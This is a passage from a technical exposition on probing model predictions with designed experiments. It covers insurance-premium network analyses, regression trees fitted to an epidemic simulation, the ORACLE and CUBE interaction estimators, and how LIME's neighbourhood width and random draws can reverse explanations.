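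Barton measured how far each query was from its three nearest records to find out whether distance from the data explained the negative premiums. He rescaled every input to run from −1 to +1, so a difference of about 0.6 on each of the ten inputs gives a distance of 2. Queries with negative premiums were "a bit farther" from the data than those with positive ones. Barton concluded that the negative values might come from a poor fit or might be real, and he called the check inconclusive.

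The distance measure is part of the problem. Changing a yes/no input such as transplants moves a query by 2, while changing the age from 18 to 49 moves it by only 1.3. By this measure, an 18-year-old with a transplant and three surgeries is closer to an otherwise identical 49-year-old than to an otherwise identical 18-year-old without the transplant. The distances also depend on the four inputs whose values the slides omit. If Barton had set those halfway between no and yes, they alone would have put every query at least 2 away from every record.

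The analyst could check more directly by counting the records that share a query's age group, surgeries and transplant status. She could also retrain the network several times from different random starting weights. If the new networks gave similar premiums for 54-year-olds but widely different ones for 18-year-old surgical patients, she would know that the data do not determine the premiums for the surgical patients. The current network would still return a negative premium, whatever either check showed.

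The same problem can arise with a model fitted to simulation runs rather than records of people. Barton warns that some points of a grid may be far from any run, even when the analyst chose the runs to fill the space.

### What an analysis of interactions found in the same data

Borgonovo and colleagues studied their network with Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a change in the output among the inputs. For pairs of inputs, they used an extension called Shapley-Owen values. They compared each policyholder with an average policyholder, whose value on every input is the mean across all records.

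This comparison is a two-level factorial experiment in disguise. The low level of each input is the average policyholder's value and the high level is the real policyholder's. With ten inputs there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 mixtures of the two people, so a complete calculation for all 986 policyholders takes about a million queries. To find the joint effect of two inputs i and j, the analyst computes

f(both switched) − f(only i switched) − f(only j switched) + f(neither switched)

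where f is the predicted premium and "switched" means moved from the average policyholder's value to the real one's. She computes this for every setting of the other eight inputs and takes a weighted average. Borgonovo and colleagues note that the expression is the usual two-factor interaction from the design of experiments. It is twice the interaction defined for the lender, because it leaves out the halving.

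The pair with the largest joint effect was an age over 50 together with at least two surgeries, and the effect was positive. They interpret this as an increase in the premium, but a positive joint effect doesn't establish that surgeries raise anyone's premium. It can be consistent with Barton's finding that premiums generally fall with surgeries. Suppose the network predicts a premium of 24,000 for a person of average age with few surgeries and 14,000 with three, and for a 66-year-old it predicts 30,000 with few and 27,000 with three. Surgeries lower the premium at both ages, but they lower it less for the older person, so the joint effect is (27 − 30) − (14 − 24) = +7 thousand.

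In this invented example, the result depends heavily on the 14,000 for a person of average age with three surgeries. If the average age in the file is below 49, the records contain no such person. The average policyholder is also artificial, with a fraction of a transplant and a fraction of a surgery, and Borgonovo and colleagues acknowledge that this need not be a real person. Their method therefore has the same problem as Barton's grid, but readers can't see the unrealistic queries because they are included in an average.

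In a second analysis, they measured how much of the variation in predicted premiums two inputs explain together. The method groups policyholders who are similar on an input, takes the difference between the group's average premium and the overall average, and squares it. Age and surgeries had a strongly negative joint value, especially for people over 60 with two or three surgeries. This result comes from the analysis of variation, although Barton's slides present it as a result about changes in premium.

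Suppose the overall average is 24,000. People over 60 average 30,000, people with three surgeries average 29,000, and people over 60 with three surgeries average 30,000. The squared differences, in millions, are 36 for age, 25 for surgeries and 36 for both, so the joint value is 36 − 36 − 25 = −25. Once we know that a policyholder is over 60, learning that they have had three surgeries doesn't change the average, so Borgonovo and colleagues call the two inputs redundant. We should expect some redundancy in these data, because everyone with several surgeries is at least 49. The redundancy depends on who is in the data as well as on the network. The grid includes every combination of age and surgeries, which removes the link between them, so it can't detect this redundancy. It can, however, show what the network predicts for combinations missing from the data, such as someone under 49 with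 three surgeries.

The results for transplants also depend on the comparison. Relative to the average policyholder, a transplant raised the premium more than any other factor at every age. Borgonovo and colleagues also compared the policyholders with the lowest and highest premiums at each age, which holds age fixed, as a column of Barton's grid does. In that comparison, transplants were the main reason for the higher premium only above age 30. This fits Barton's finding that the network's premium for most 18-year-olds is no higher with a transplant, but the support is weak because few young policyholders have had one.

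Barton points out that the Shapley-Owen analysis did not reveal where the odd predictions were. Borgonovo and colleagues explained differences between premiums, which does not require looking at the premium predicted for each mixture. An analyst can find impossible outputs by sorting the grid's 1,280 answers. The analysis of variation is more useful for learning which inputs matter among actual customers, because it compares groups of real policyholders.

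### The same simulation, two different trees

Barton's other example is a simulation of an influenza epidemic rather than a network, but it shows how much a surrogate can depend on the queries used to fit it. The simulation predicts the total number of infections from four factors with three levels each. Vaccination and quarantine are each set to 0, 30 or 60%. The virus's infectiousness is at a baseline or 50% above or below it, and the time a person stays contagious is at a baseline or two days longer or shorter. A full grid has 3⁴ = 81 combinations.

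Barton fitted regression trees to the results. A regression tree divides the runs into groups by a series of yes/no questions, such as whether infectiousness is high, and predicts a single number for each final group, normally the average of its responses. With the software's default settings, the tree for the full grid had five levels of questions, an R² of 0.80 and a layout he found hard to interpret. Limiting it to four levels gave a more readable tree with an R² of 0.91. The increase is puzzling because removing questions can't normally improve a tree's fit to the data used to build it. The two figures may come from different settings or different ways of calculating R².

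Barton then fitted a tree to an orthogonal array, a fractional design in which every pair of levels of any two factors appears equally often. This tree had an R² of 0.94. Both trees split first on infectiousness. The tree from the full grid split next on vaccination, but one branch of the tree from the array split next on the number of contagious days. In one comparison, the tree from the full grid predicted 225,000 infections and the tree from the array predicted 103,000.

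The slides don't give the combination of factor levels behind these two figures. The combination probably includes high infectiousness, because Barton's plot of the simulation shows relatively few infections at low and middle levels of infectiousness, regardless of the other factors. Vaccination has a strong effect only when infectiousness is high, and even then the effect weakens if people are contagious for fewer days or more of them quarantine. Most infections are therefore in one corner of the grid.

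A tree fitted to only a few runs can easily misjudge such a corner. The full grid has 27 runs with high infectiousness, nine of which have no vaccination. An orthogonal array can cover four three-level factors in as few as nine runs. Only three of those would have high infectiousness, each with a different level of vaccination, quarantine and contagious days. A tree that puts these three runs in one group predicts their average, which may be far below the worst case. Barton's array may have been larger, but any fraction of the grid leaves out some of the runs that would separate the worst case from milder ones. He found the same contrast with trees that fit a small linear formula in each group. These were somewhat interpretable when fitted to the full grid, but not when fitted to the array.

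If each R² measures how well a tree fits the runs it was built from, 0.94 is not evidence that the tree from the array is better, because a few runs are easier to fit than 81. Anyone who has the full grid can compare the trees fairly by using both to predict all 81 results. The full grid already contains the simulation's result for the disputed combination, so no tree is needed there.

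## Randomised fractional designs and their errors

With more inputs or a slower network, a full grid becomes impractical and the analyst has to go back to testing a fraction of the combinations. A fraction chosen by a fixed rule can mislead her, as it did the lender's analyst, whose rule D = ABC merged two interactions that happened to cancel. If she draws the rule at random, she may still be unlucky, but she can work out how large her error will be on average. CUBE, a method for estimating interactions between pairs of inputs, relies on this. It appeared in 2026 in a revised preprint that had originally proposed a different method, ORACLE.

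### ORACLE, the earlier method

*ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) sorts the values of each input into a few bins and fits a surrogate made of tables. Each input has a table with one main effect per bin, and each pair of inputs has a two-way table of interactions. The surrogate's prediction is a constant plus one entry from every table. *ORACLE* then shifts the entries so that each row and column of a two-way table averages zero, and measures an interaction's strength by the typical size of its table's entries. With two bins per input and a full factorial, this gives the same surrogate as the lender's, and an interaction's strength is the size of its coefficient.

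ORACLE was compared with five estimators based on Shapley values, using networks trained on three regression problems. These were an artificial problem with five two-level factors, a set of airfoil noise measurements with five inputs, and a benchmark called kin8nm with eight. The ranking score equals 1 when a method puts the strongest pairs of inputs in the right order. ORACLE scored 1 on the artificial problem, 0.91 on the airfoil data and 0.99 on kin8nm. The best Shapley-based estimators scored 0.80 on the airfoil data and 0.94 on kin8nm.

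The airfoil result is weaker than it looks, because ORACLE's confidence interval (0.69 to 1.00) lies within that of the best competing method (0.59 to 1.00), and a simpler method that averages the answers for each pair separately scored 0.99. Kim and colleagues also graded every method against ORACLE's own definition of an interaction, which Shapley-based methods are not designed to estimate. On inputs extracted from an image network and a text network, ORACLE mostly did worse than the competing methods. Kim and colleagues note that the results depend on the binning, that many cells are nearly empty when there are many inputs or narrow bins, and that the surrogate leaves out interactions among three or more inputs.

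The airfoil figures show a more basic problem. In a balanced design, the variation due to each term adds up to the variation that the whole surrogate explains. Here the terms add up to more than twice that amount, because ORACLE fits its tables to the network's outputs for existing records, sorted into bins, and the inputs in those records are correlated. Counting shared variation more than once also makes the surrogate look better than it is. Kim and colleagues report the unexplained variation as 26% of the inflated sum, but it is 44% of the total variation they report.

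### How CUBE chooses its queries

CUBE starts from two records, the case to be explained and a background record from the training data. Each factor's two levels are its values in these records, so every query mixes the two. The background record is real, so it has no fractional values, unlike the average policyholder in the insurance study, but a mixture of two real people can still describe a person who could not exist. CUBE switches categories such as occupation as a whole, before the software converts them to yes/no columns, so no query has two occupations or none.

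The analyst then gives each factor a different random label, a string of binary digits that are not all zeros. Three digits allow seven labels and give eight rows, one for each string from 000 to 111. To find a factor's code in a row, she counts the positions where both the label and the row's string have a 1. The code is +1 if the count is even and −1 if it is odd. For example, a factor labelled 110 gets −1 in row 011, because they share a 1 only in the middle position. The resulting columns are balanced, like those of the earlier designs.

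Multiplying two columns gives a third column from the same family. Its label has a 1 wherever the two original labels differ and a 0 wherever they agree, so 110 and 011 combine to 101. Two pairs of factors are therefore aliased if the labels in each pair combine to the same string.

Next, she tosses a coin for each factor and, on tails, reverses all the signs in its column. She then adds the reversal of every row, a query in which each factor has the opposite level. This turns M rows into B = 2M queries, so eight rows become 16. M must be a power of two and larger than the number of factors, so 64 queries can handle up to 31 factors. Finally, she calculates the coefficient of each pair as in the worked example.

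Suppose the lender draws the labels 100 for income (A), 010 for time in the job (B), 001 for debt (C) and 111 for age (D). The column for D is then the product of the other three columns, or minus that product, depending on the coin tosses. Reversing all four codes preserves this rule, because reversing A, B and C also reverses their product. Her 16 queries therefore consist of one of the two half fractions, run twice, and the network gives the same answers both times.

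If D gets the label 110 instead, D equals AB or −AB in the first eight queries and the opposite in the reversed eight, so the 16 queries together make the full factorial. Of the 35 ways to choose four labels from seven, 7 give a repeated half fraction and 28 give the full factorial. The analyst finds the true AB coefficient of 5 with probability 4/5, and otherwise gets 0 or 10 with equal probability. An analyst who can run 16 queries for four factors should run the full factorial, but with more factors she can't, and some merging is unavoidable.

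### What reversal removes

The lender's network gives 72 points to an applicant with the higher income, ten years in the job, a large debt and an age of 30, whose codes are (+1, +1, +1, −1). It gives 48 to the applicant with all four codes reversed, (−1, −1, −1, +1). The two scores average 60, which is the constant plus the two interactions, 50 + 5 + 5. Half the difference is 12, the sum of the main effects, 10 + 6 − 4.

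This separation works for any network. Reversing all the codes changes the sign of a product of an odd number of codes, but not of an even number. The product for a pair, such as AB, is therefore the same in a query and its reversal, so the estimate adds the two responses with the same sign. The main effects, three-factor interactions and all other odd-order terms cancel exactly within each pair of queries, however large they are. The experiment on the slow filtration cycle used the same method.

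The reversed query in each pair adds no new information about even-order terms, so 64 queries supply only 32 independent numbers about two-factor interactions. In one test, Kim and colleagues replaced the reversed queries with the same rows under a second set of random signs. This halved the squared error when the only other term was an interaction between two unrelated factors, but it also let main effects and three-factor interactions affect the estimate.

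Reversal is therefore worthwhile when the odd-order terms it removes from the estimate have a larger sum of squares than the even-order terms that remain. The squares of the lender's main effects sum to 152, and those of the two interactions sum to 50. Networks with strong main effects are common enough to make reversal a sensible default, but an analyst who has already subtracted the main effects from the responses has less reason to use half of her queries on it.

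### The alias formula and the expected error

Let S be the pair whose coefficient the analyst wants and R any other set of factors. What matters is which factors belong to exactly one of the two sets. Suppose there are s of them. R contaminates the estimate for S if s is even and the labels of these s factors combine to all zeros, an event that Kim and colleagues call a collision. The estimate is

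estimate of c_S = c_S + Σ ± c_R

where the sum runs over all the sets R that collide with S, and each plus or minus is the product of the random signs of the s factors. For the pair AB and the pair CD, s is 4, and they collide when the four labels combine to 000.

The random signs make positive and negative errors equally likely, so the estimate is correct on average over all possible designs. They also make the errors from different sets independent enough that, when the analyst squares the total error and averages it, all the cross-products vanish. The mean squared error is therefore exactly

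Σ p_s(B) × c_R²

where the sum runs over every set R except S, and p_s(B) is the probability of a collision with B queries. If every sign were fixed at + instead, the mean squared error from a single unrelated pair would be the same, but all the errors would point in one direction.

The probability is zero when s is odd, because of reversal. It is also zero when s is 2, because two different labels can't combine to all zeros. For other even values it is

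p_s(B) = [1 + (M − 1)(−1)^(s/2) a_s] / M

where M = B/2 and a_s is the number of ways to choose s/2 items from M/2, divided by the number of ways to choose s items from M. The largest value occurs at s = 4, where the formula simplifies to 2/(B − 6). This gives the bound

mean squared error ≤ 2/(B − 6) × V

where V is the sum of the squared coefficients of all the sets that can collide with S. The number of factors doesn't appear in the bound. In simulations with between 8 and 127 factors, Kim and colleagues held V fixed and found that the error for a given number of queries stayed near the predicted value as factors were added. The match was less reliable when the other terms were six-factor interactions, and in some of those tests the observed error differed appreciably from the prediction. A network with more inputs may also have a larger V.

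The interaction that CUBE reports is four times the coefficient. It is the double difference from the insurance example, averaged over all settings of the other factors. For income and time in the job, it is 4 × 5 = 20 points. This scaling also multiplies errors by four and squared errors by sixteen.

Game theorists call this average the Banzhaf interaction index. It gives every setting of the other factors equal weight, whereas the Shapley-Owen values in the insurance study use unequal weights. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) describes an earlier result that if an analyst codes the levels as 0 and 1 and fits a surrogate of a given order by least squares to all the combinations, the coefficients of the highest-order terms are the Banzhaf interactions. With the codes −1 and +1, the coefficients for pairs are a quarter as large,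 which explains the factor of four.

### Twelve factors and 64 queries

With 64 queries there are 32 rows and 31 possible labels. Suppose factors 1 and 2 already have their labels, and call the combination of these two labels w. Factor 3 gets one of the remaining 29 labels at random. If that label is w, no label for factor 4 can produce a collision. With probability 28/29 it is a different label, and then exactly one of the 28 labels left for factor 4 makes the labels of factors 3 and 4 combine to w as well. The probability of a collision is therefore 28/29 × 1/28 = 1/29, which agrees with the formula.

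| Other term in the network | Factors in exactly one of the two sets | Probability of contaminating a given pair |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 0 |
| Any main effect or other odd-order term | odd | 0 |
| Pair sharing one factor with the given pair | 2 | 0 |
| Pair sharing no factor with it | 4 | 3.4% (1/29) |
| Four-factor term containing both of its factors | 2 | 0 |
| Four-factor term containing one of them | 4 | 3.4% (1/29) |
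| Four-factor term containing neither | 6 | 3.1% |

Each of the 45 pairs that share no factor with a given pair has a 1/29 probability of being merged with it, so on average the given pair's estimate includes 1.6 other pairs. No choice of labels can keep all pairs separate, because twelve factors make 66 pairs and the labels of each pair combine to one of only 31 strings. A CUBE design with these numbers always has resolution IV, like the lender's first eight queries, and randomisation only decides which pairs are merged.

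Higher-order terms add to the contamination. Of the 4,095 other coefficients in the general expansion, 1,981 can be aliased with a given pair, and about 63 are in an average design. If the network has few strong interactions, most of these 63 are close to zero and add little error.

The same arithmetic shows how much CUBE gains over simpler sampling. An analyst could draw 32 queries completely at random, add their reversals and measure how the responses vary with the product of the pair's codes. Every other even-order term would then add 1/31 of its squared coefficient to the expected squared error, slightly less than the 1/29 that an unrelated pair adds under CUBE. CUBE does better only because it exactly cancels some terms, such as the 20 pairs that share one factor with the given pair. If a network had all 66 pairwise interactions at equal strength and nothing of higher order, the expected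 squared error would be 45/29, or 1.55 times the square of one coefficient, with CUBE and 65/31, or 2.10 times, with random sampling, a reduction of about a quarter. With eight factors the reduction would be about 40%, because a larger share of the pairs overlap.

### Networks that look alike but have different errors

The bound depends on V, which the analyst doesn't know. Kim and colleagues designed their first three experiments to test whether easily measured properties of a network could replace V.

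In the first experiment, they compared two functions of 12 factors, using 64 queries:

- first function = g + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄
- second function = g + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄x₅

Here g is half the sum of the codes x₅ to x₁₂. Over all 4,096 combinations, the two functions produce the same outputs with the same frequencies, and they have the same main effects and pairwise interactions. CUBE always estimates the coefficient of x₁x₂ correctly in the first function, because the four-factor term contains both x₁ and x₂ and cancels. In the second function, the four-factor term contains only x₁. It is aliased with x₁x₂ in one design out of 29, and the estimate is then 0 or 2 instead of 1. The expected squared error is therefore zero for the first function and 1/29 for the second. An analyst could not tell the two functions apart from the quantities usually reported about a network, such as its average output,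 spread or main effects.

The second experiment examined the consequences of the squared error while holding it constant. It used two functions, both with a coefficient of 0.8 for x₁x₂. In the first, the only other term was x₃x₄, with a coefficient of 1. The second spread the same sum of squared coefficients evenly over all 45 pairs of the remaining ten factors, each with a coefficient of 0.15. The mean squared error for x₁x₂ is 1/29 in both cases.

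When x₃x₄ is the only other term, the estimate is exactly right in 28 out of 29 designs. In the other design, the error is equally likely to be +1 or −1, which makes the estimate 1.8 or −0.2. An analyst therefore has a 1/58 chance of getting the wrong sign and reporting that two inputs weaken each other's effect when they reinforce it. With 45 small terms, a wrong sign is impossible. Two pairs that collide with x₁x₂ can't share a factor, because their other factors would need the same label, so at most five of the 45 pairs can collide in any one design. Their combined error is at most 5 × 0.149 = 0.745, which is less than the true value of 0.8.

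Many small interactions are not safer in general than one large one. Kim and colleagues repeated the calculation for other values of the target coefficient and found that, for weak targets, the many small terms reverse the sign more often than the single large one. A large interaction causes rare but serious errors, while small ones cause frequent errors that matter only if the target is also small. The mean squared error is the same in both situations, so an analyst who cares about the direction of an effect can't rely on it alone.

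For the third experiment, Kim and colleagues took models trained on real data and calculated their responses to every mixture of a case and a background record. They then rearranged the coefficients of the four-factor terms so that the largest ones belonged to the sets most likely to collide with the strongest pair. This left every pairwise interaction, the total variance of the responses and the expected error averaged over all pairs unchanged. But it could raise the expected error for the strongest pair, while the errors of other pairs fell to compensate. Readers of an explanation usually look at the strongest pair first, and its estimate can be poor even when the average error over all pairs, which studies often use to score such estimators, is low.

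### The comparison at equal cost

The fourth experiment compared CUBE with other methods on the public datasets California Housing, white-wine Quality and Adult, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For each dataset, Kim and colleagues trained an ensemble of 400 decision trees and a neural network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. The three problems are small enough that the researchers could query the models on every mixture of a case and a background record, calculate the true interactions and measure each method's error directly.

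| Dataset | Inputs | Queries for the exact answer | Pairs of inputs | Fewest queries for a joint fit with reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 8 | 256 | 28 | 58 |
| Wine Quality | 11 | 2,048 | 55 | 112 |
| Adult | 14 | 16,384 | 91 | 184 |

This comparison is fairer than the one for ORACLE. All the methods estimate Banzhaf interactions, including SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ, two sampling methods that the ORACLE study had used to estimate Shapley interactions. Each method had the same number of queries, and repeated queries counted towards the total. Counting repeats penalises methods that often repeat queries, since in practice an analyst could store the network's outputs and reuse them.

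In a follow-up study, Kim and colleagues tested whether the choice of records affects the results. They compared CUBE with random queries and their reversals, using 64 queries and, for each model, three background records and twelve cases. CUBE had a lower average error for every background, and its errors were close to those the formula predicts. However, the two methods' errors for individual explanations overlapped, so CUBE was not always more accurate for a particular case. CUBE also reported the wrong sign less often, but the signs of the weakest interactions, those with coefficients below 1% of the standard deviation of the responses, remained very uncertain.

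The stronger alternatives to CUBE are two methods that fit many effects at once. Faith-Banzhaf-2 fits a constant, all the main effects and all the pairwise interactions to the network's outputs by least squares. It has the same target as CUBE because the Faith-Banzhaf index and the Banzhaf interaction index are equal for the highest-order terms in the fit, as noted in a proof in *Faith-Shap* (2022). ProxySPEX, which a later section explains, fits an ensemble of trees to the outputs and calculates the interactions from the trees. Kim and colleagues accept that joint regression can be more accurate than CUBE, and their proof that CUBE is optimal covers only one class of estimators.

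Joint fitting has an advantage over CUBE, which estimates each interaction by a separate average and treats everything else as noise. When queries are drawn at random, the columns for two different pairs are usually partly correlated, so each average picks up a little of every other interaction. A regression estimates these other interactions at the same time and subtracts them, so the only errors left come from terms it omits.

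The lender's network is an extreme case because it has no interactions among three or four factors. Its even-order part therefore has only seven possible coefficients, the constant and six pairs. A regression on any seven of the eight pairs of reversed queries would recover all seven exactly from 14 queries, while CUBE has a one-in-five chance of getting AB wrong with 16. Running the regression on CUBE's own queries would not help in the unlucky designs. The regularity that lets CUBE cancel some terms perfectly also makes the AB and CD columns identical (or exact opposites) in those designs, so no fit can separate them.

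Regression, however, needs at least one more pair of reversed queries than there are pairs of inputs, because each pair of queries supplies only one equation for the even-order terms. The last column of the table follows from this. With 64 queries, a joint fit is barely possible for California Housing, and it has no unique solution for Wine Quality or Adult unless the analyst adds assumptions. A fit just above the minimum can also be unstable, because it has almost no spare equations and any higher-order terms in the network distort it. Faith-Banzhaf-2 should therefore do better than CUBE when there are many queries relative to the number of pairs of inputs and interactions among four or more factors are weak. CUBE is more useful when the analyst has too few queries for a regression.

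ProxySPEX doesn't have the same minimum, because trees need not estimate every pair. It should do well when a few splits account for most of the response, as they often do in a tree ensemble, and less well when the response depends on many effects that are too small to detect from a few dozen answers. Half of the models in the experiment were themselves tree ensembles, built with the same software as ProxySPEX's surrogate, so the results for the neural networks are more relevant to explaining a neural network.

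Given all three problems, sampling may not be worthwhile. The exact calculation for Adult takes 16,384 queries, which a network of this size can process in seconds, and the result has no sampling error. Estimates from 64 queries make sense if the analyst wants to explain many thousands of cases, each query is slow or costs money, or there are too many inputs to try every combination.

### What the guarantee means for one explanation

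An analyst can replace the unknown V in the bound with the variance of the network's responses over all the mixtures, because V can't be larger than that. Suppose a network has 12 inputs and the scores of the mixtures have a standard deviation of 10 points, so their variance is 100. With 64 queries, the mean squared error of a coefficient is at most 100/29, and its square root is 1.9. Multiplying by four gives a typical error of up to 7.4 points in the reported interaction. A reported interaction of 5 points would then be weak evidence of any interaction. To bring the bound below one point, she would need all 4,096 queries of the full factorial, which has no error.

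The actual error is often much smaller, because V excludes main effects. If main effects account for 80% of the variance, the bound falls from 7.4 points to 3.3. The analyst can estimate the main effects' share from the queries she already has, since half the difference between a query and its reversal contains only odd-order terms, and their average only even-order terms. But this too is an estimate from 64 queries. The first experiment also showed that two networks with the same variance and main effects can have quite different errors for the same pair.

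Even an exact value of V would not certify a particular explanation, because the bound describes an average over all the designs the analyst might have drawn, and she has drawn only one. In the example with x₃x₄, most of these designs give a perfect answer and a few give an error larger than the interaction, but the analyst cannot tell from the estimate which kind she has drawn. Kim and colleagues say that CUBE provides no certificate for a single run.

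However, the analyst knows which labels she drew, so she can list the pairs that are merged in her design, though she can't tell how large their interactions are. If income × debt shares its estimate with age × occupation, she can report this instead of naming one of them as the cause.

She can also split her queries between two independent designs. In a single design of 128 queries, an unrelated pair collides with the given one with probability 1/61, so an unrelated interaction with a coefficient of 1 adds 1/61 to the expected squared error. If she averages the estimates from two designs of 64 queries each, it adds 1/58, which is almost as good. But if such a collision happens in only one of the two designs, their estimates will disagree, a warning she wouldn't get from a single large design. In the example with x₃x₄, both designs would give the same wrong answer with a probability of only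 1/1,682.

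## Choosing queries to explain a single prediction

CUBE explains a prediction by comparing the case with one other record, which may describe a very different person. An applicant refused a loan may care more about small changes, such as how a slightly higher income would affect her score. The best-known method for studying such changes is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. It fits a linear surrogate to the model's predictions for queries scattered around the case.

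A local surrogate can be simpler than a global one. In the worked example, the benefit of a higher income depended on time in the job, so a global surrogate needed an interaction term. Two local surrogates, one for an applicant with ten years in the job and one for a newcomer, can omit that term because each has its own slope for income.

### A random experiment around one case

The analyst first divides every input by its standard deviation in the training data, so that a distance of 1 means one standard deviation. She then draws queries at random from a normal distribution and records the network's response to each. The distribution can be centred on the average of the training data or on the case being explained. Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025), in *Green LIME*, prefer to centre it on the case, because queries far from the case will get very little weight.

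Each query gets a weight that depends on its distance d from the case:

weight = exp(−d²/(2κ²))

κ is the width of the neighbourhood. The case itself has a weight of 1, a query one width away has 0.61, and a query three widths away has 0.01. The analyst then chooses the constant and coefficients that minimise the weighted sum of squared differences between the surrogate's outputs and the network's. LIME multiplies each coefficient by the case's rescaled value for that input and reports the result as the input's contribution. If an applicant's income is below average, a positive coefficient on income therefore gives a negative contribution.

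In LIME's software, the default width is ¾√m, where m is the number of inputs. A random draw typically lies about √m from the case, as far as a query that differs from the case by one standard deviation on every input. At the default width, a query at that distance has a weight of exp(−8/9), so it counts about 41% as much as the case, however many inputs there are. The default therefore treats "local" broadly.

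The software also sorts numerical inputs into bins by default. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that two cases in the same bins then receive the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. If one income bin ran from 30,000 to 45,000, applicants at either end would get the same account of their income, while an applicant just above 45,000 could get a very different one. Stadler and colleagues omit the binning because it discards information, and the rest of this section omits it too.

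### How the width can reverse a slope

Suppose another lender's network scores an applicant who earns 45,000. With all her other inputs fixed, the score varies with income as follows.

| Income | Score | Weight at a width of 5,000 | Weight at a width of 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 35 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| 35,000 | 50 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| 40,000 | 53 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 45,000 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 50,000 | 47 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
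| 55,000 | 50 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| 60,000 | 65 | 0.01 | 0.61 |

The score rises over the whole range but dips in the middle. Between 40,000 and 50,000 it falls by 3 points per 5,000 of income, between 35,000 and 55,000 it doesn't change overall, and between 30,000 and 60,000 it rises by 5 points per 5,000. The slope of the fitted line is an average of these three slopes, in which each pair of incomes counts in proportion to its weight times its squared distance from the case. Measuring distance in steps of 5,000, the narrow width gives

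(−3 × 0.607 + 0 × 0.541 + 5 × 0.100) / (0.607 + 0.541 + 0.100) = −1.1

and the wide one gives

(−3 × 0.946 + 0 × 3.203 + 5 × 5.459) / (0.946 + 3.203 + 5.459) = +2.5

According to one explanation, a higher income lowers the applicant's score, while according to the other, it raises the score. The slope changes sign at a width of about 6,100. If the standard deviation of income in the training data is 15,000, LIME's default width for one input is 11,250, which gives a slope of +2.2.

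Each answer is correct for a different size of change. A raise of 5,000 would lower the applicant's score by 3 points, while a raise of 15,000 would increase it by 15, so an explanation that gives a slope is incomplete unless it also gives the width over which the slope was estimated.

The width is hard to choose in advance. It should be small where the response bends sharply and can be larger where the response is nearly straight, but an analyst usually doesn't know beforehand where the bends are. *BayLIME* (2020) concludes that there is no effective way to find the best setting, and that the best strategy is to try several and see whether the explanations make sense. *BayLIME* acknowledges that this strategy can introduce bias. For example, an analyst who expects income to help will probably stop at a width of 15,000 because the explanation matches that expectation.

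The problem is worst near the boundary between two decisions, where people most want explanations. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) applies LIME to a function of two inputs in which only one input matters and one class lies in a band between two regions of the other. Deep inside an outer region, LIME gives similar coefficients at a small and a large width, but close to the boundary, the coefficient of the input that matters differs greatly between the two.

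### How the draws can reverse it

Even at a fixed width, two runs of LIME can give different explanations because they use different random queries. In the income example with a width of 5,000, a run that queries 40,000, 45,000 and 50,000 gives a slope of −3 points per 5,000, while one that queries 35,000, 45,000 and 60,000 gives +0.9 with the same weighting formula.

With a single input, the fitted slope has the correct sign for any draws and weights if the score only rises or only falls over the range of the queries. The second run got the wrong sign because it included a query at 60,000, which lies beyond the dip. That query has a small weight, but with so few queries it still affects the line.

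LIME normally uses far more than three queries, which reduces the variation but may not remove it. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) used LIME 100 times to explain the same prediction of a 500-tree model trained on breast cancer data. Each run drew 1,000 new queries and selected the five most important inputs, which varied from run to run. Part of the variation came from the selection method, LASSO, which sets small coefficients to zero but can select irrelevant inputs by chance. More queries would help, but Zhou and colleagues note that it is hard to know how many are needed without repeating the experiment.

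*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) suggests fixing the random seed, which makes every run identical but hides the fact that a different seed could have given a different explanation. Another remedy is to use only existing training records as queries, but Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) warn in *OptiLIME* that the surrogate may then approximate the model badly where records are few.

### Replacing the draws with a design

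Green LIME keeps LIME's weights and linear surrogate but chooses the queries by a statistical criterion called D-optimality. A design here is a list of points, each with a share p of the queries. Let u be the difference between a point and the case, let w be the point's weight, and let h = (1, u₁, …, uₘ) be the list of numbers that the surrogate's constant and coefficients multiply. The D-optimal design minimises the determinant of

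R = A⁻¹BA⁻¹, with A = Σ p w hhᵀ and B = Σ p w² hhᵀ

where the sums run over the points of the design. If every response contained independent random error, R would describe how far the constant and the coefficients could be off, and how their errors go together. The set of plausible values for all of them forms an ellipsoid, and the square root of the determinant is proportional to its volume. A D-optimal design makes this ellipsoid as small as possible for a given number of queries.

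For one input, Stadler and colleagues' search finds two points at equal distances on either side of the case. The weights depend only on distance, so a query and its mirror image are equally useful. Symmetry also has an advantage that doesn't depend on random error. If the response curves upwards equally on both sides, it rises by the same amount at both queries and the curvature cancels out of the slope, much as reversing the codes cancelled odd-order terms in CUBE. Curvature that differs between the two sides, as in the income example, doesn't cancel.

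When the two points have equal weights and equal shares and each lies a distance a from the case, the weights cancel and the determinant is 1/a². A smaller determinant is better, so the criterion always prefers a wider pair and does nothing to keep the queries local. The computer search settles on nearby points because it starts with equal shares on a fixed grid and shifts them gradually, so it can stop at a pair that no small shift improves. In the one-feature test, the grid points are 0.03 apart. With a width of ¼ and a case at the centre of that grid, a pair 0.54 from the case passes the search's test for optimality, although a pair at the edge of the grid, at a distance of 3, has a determinant 31 times smaller. The nearby pair is the sensible choice, since a line between points six standard deviations apart would not explain a single case. But an analyst could place two queries by hand,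 one or two widths from the case, and lose little.

A D-optimal design often repeats queries at the same few points, which is useless for a network that always gives the same output for the same input. Stadler and colleagues therefore keep one query at each point and shift the others by small random amounts. In an example with two inputs and 500 queries, they put one query at each of four points and one at the case, and scatter the remaining 495 around the four points with a standard deviation of 0.01. They expect the outputs of complex models to fluctuate with tiny changes in the inputs, and the scattered queries average over these fluctuations. For the same reason, they don't use the exact slope at the case, which might reflect only one small fluctuation.

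They also keep the case itself in the sample, as LIME does. If the neighbourhood is too wide and the response is curved, a line fitted only to the outer points can miss the network's output for the case being explained, and the extra query pulls the line back towards it. With one input and two queries placed symmetrically around the case, however, the extra query changes only the height of the line and leaves the slope, which people read as the explanation, unchanged.

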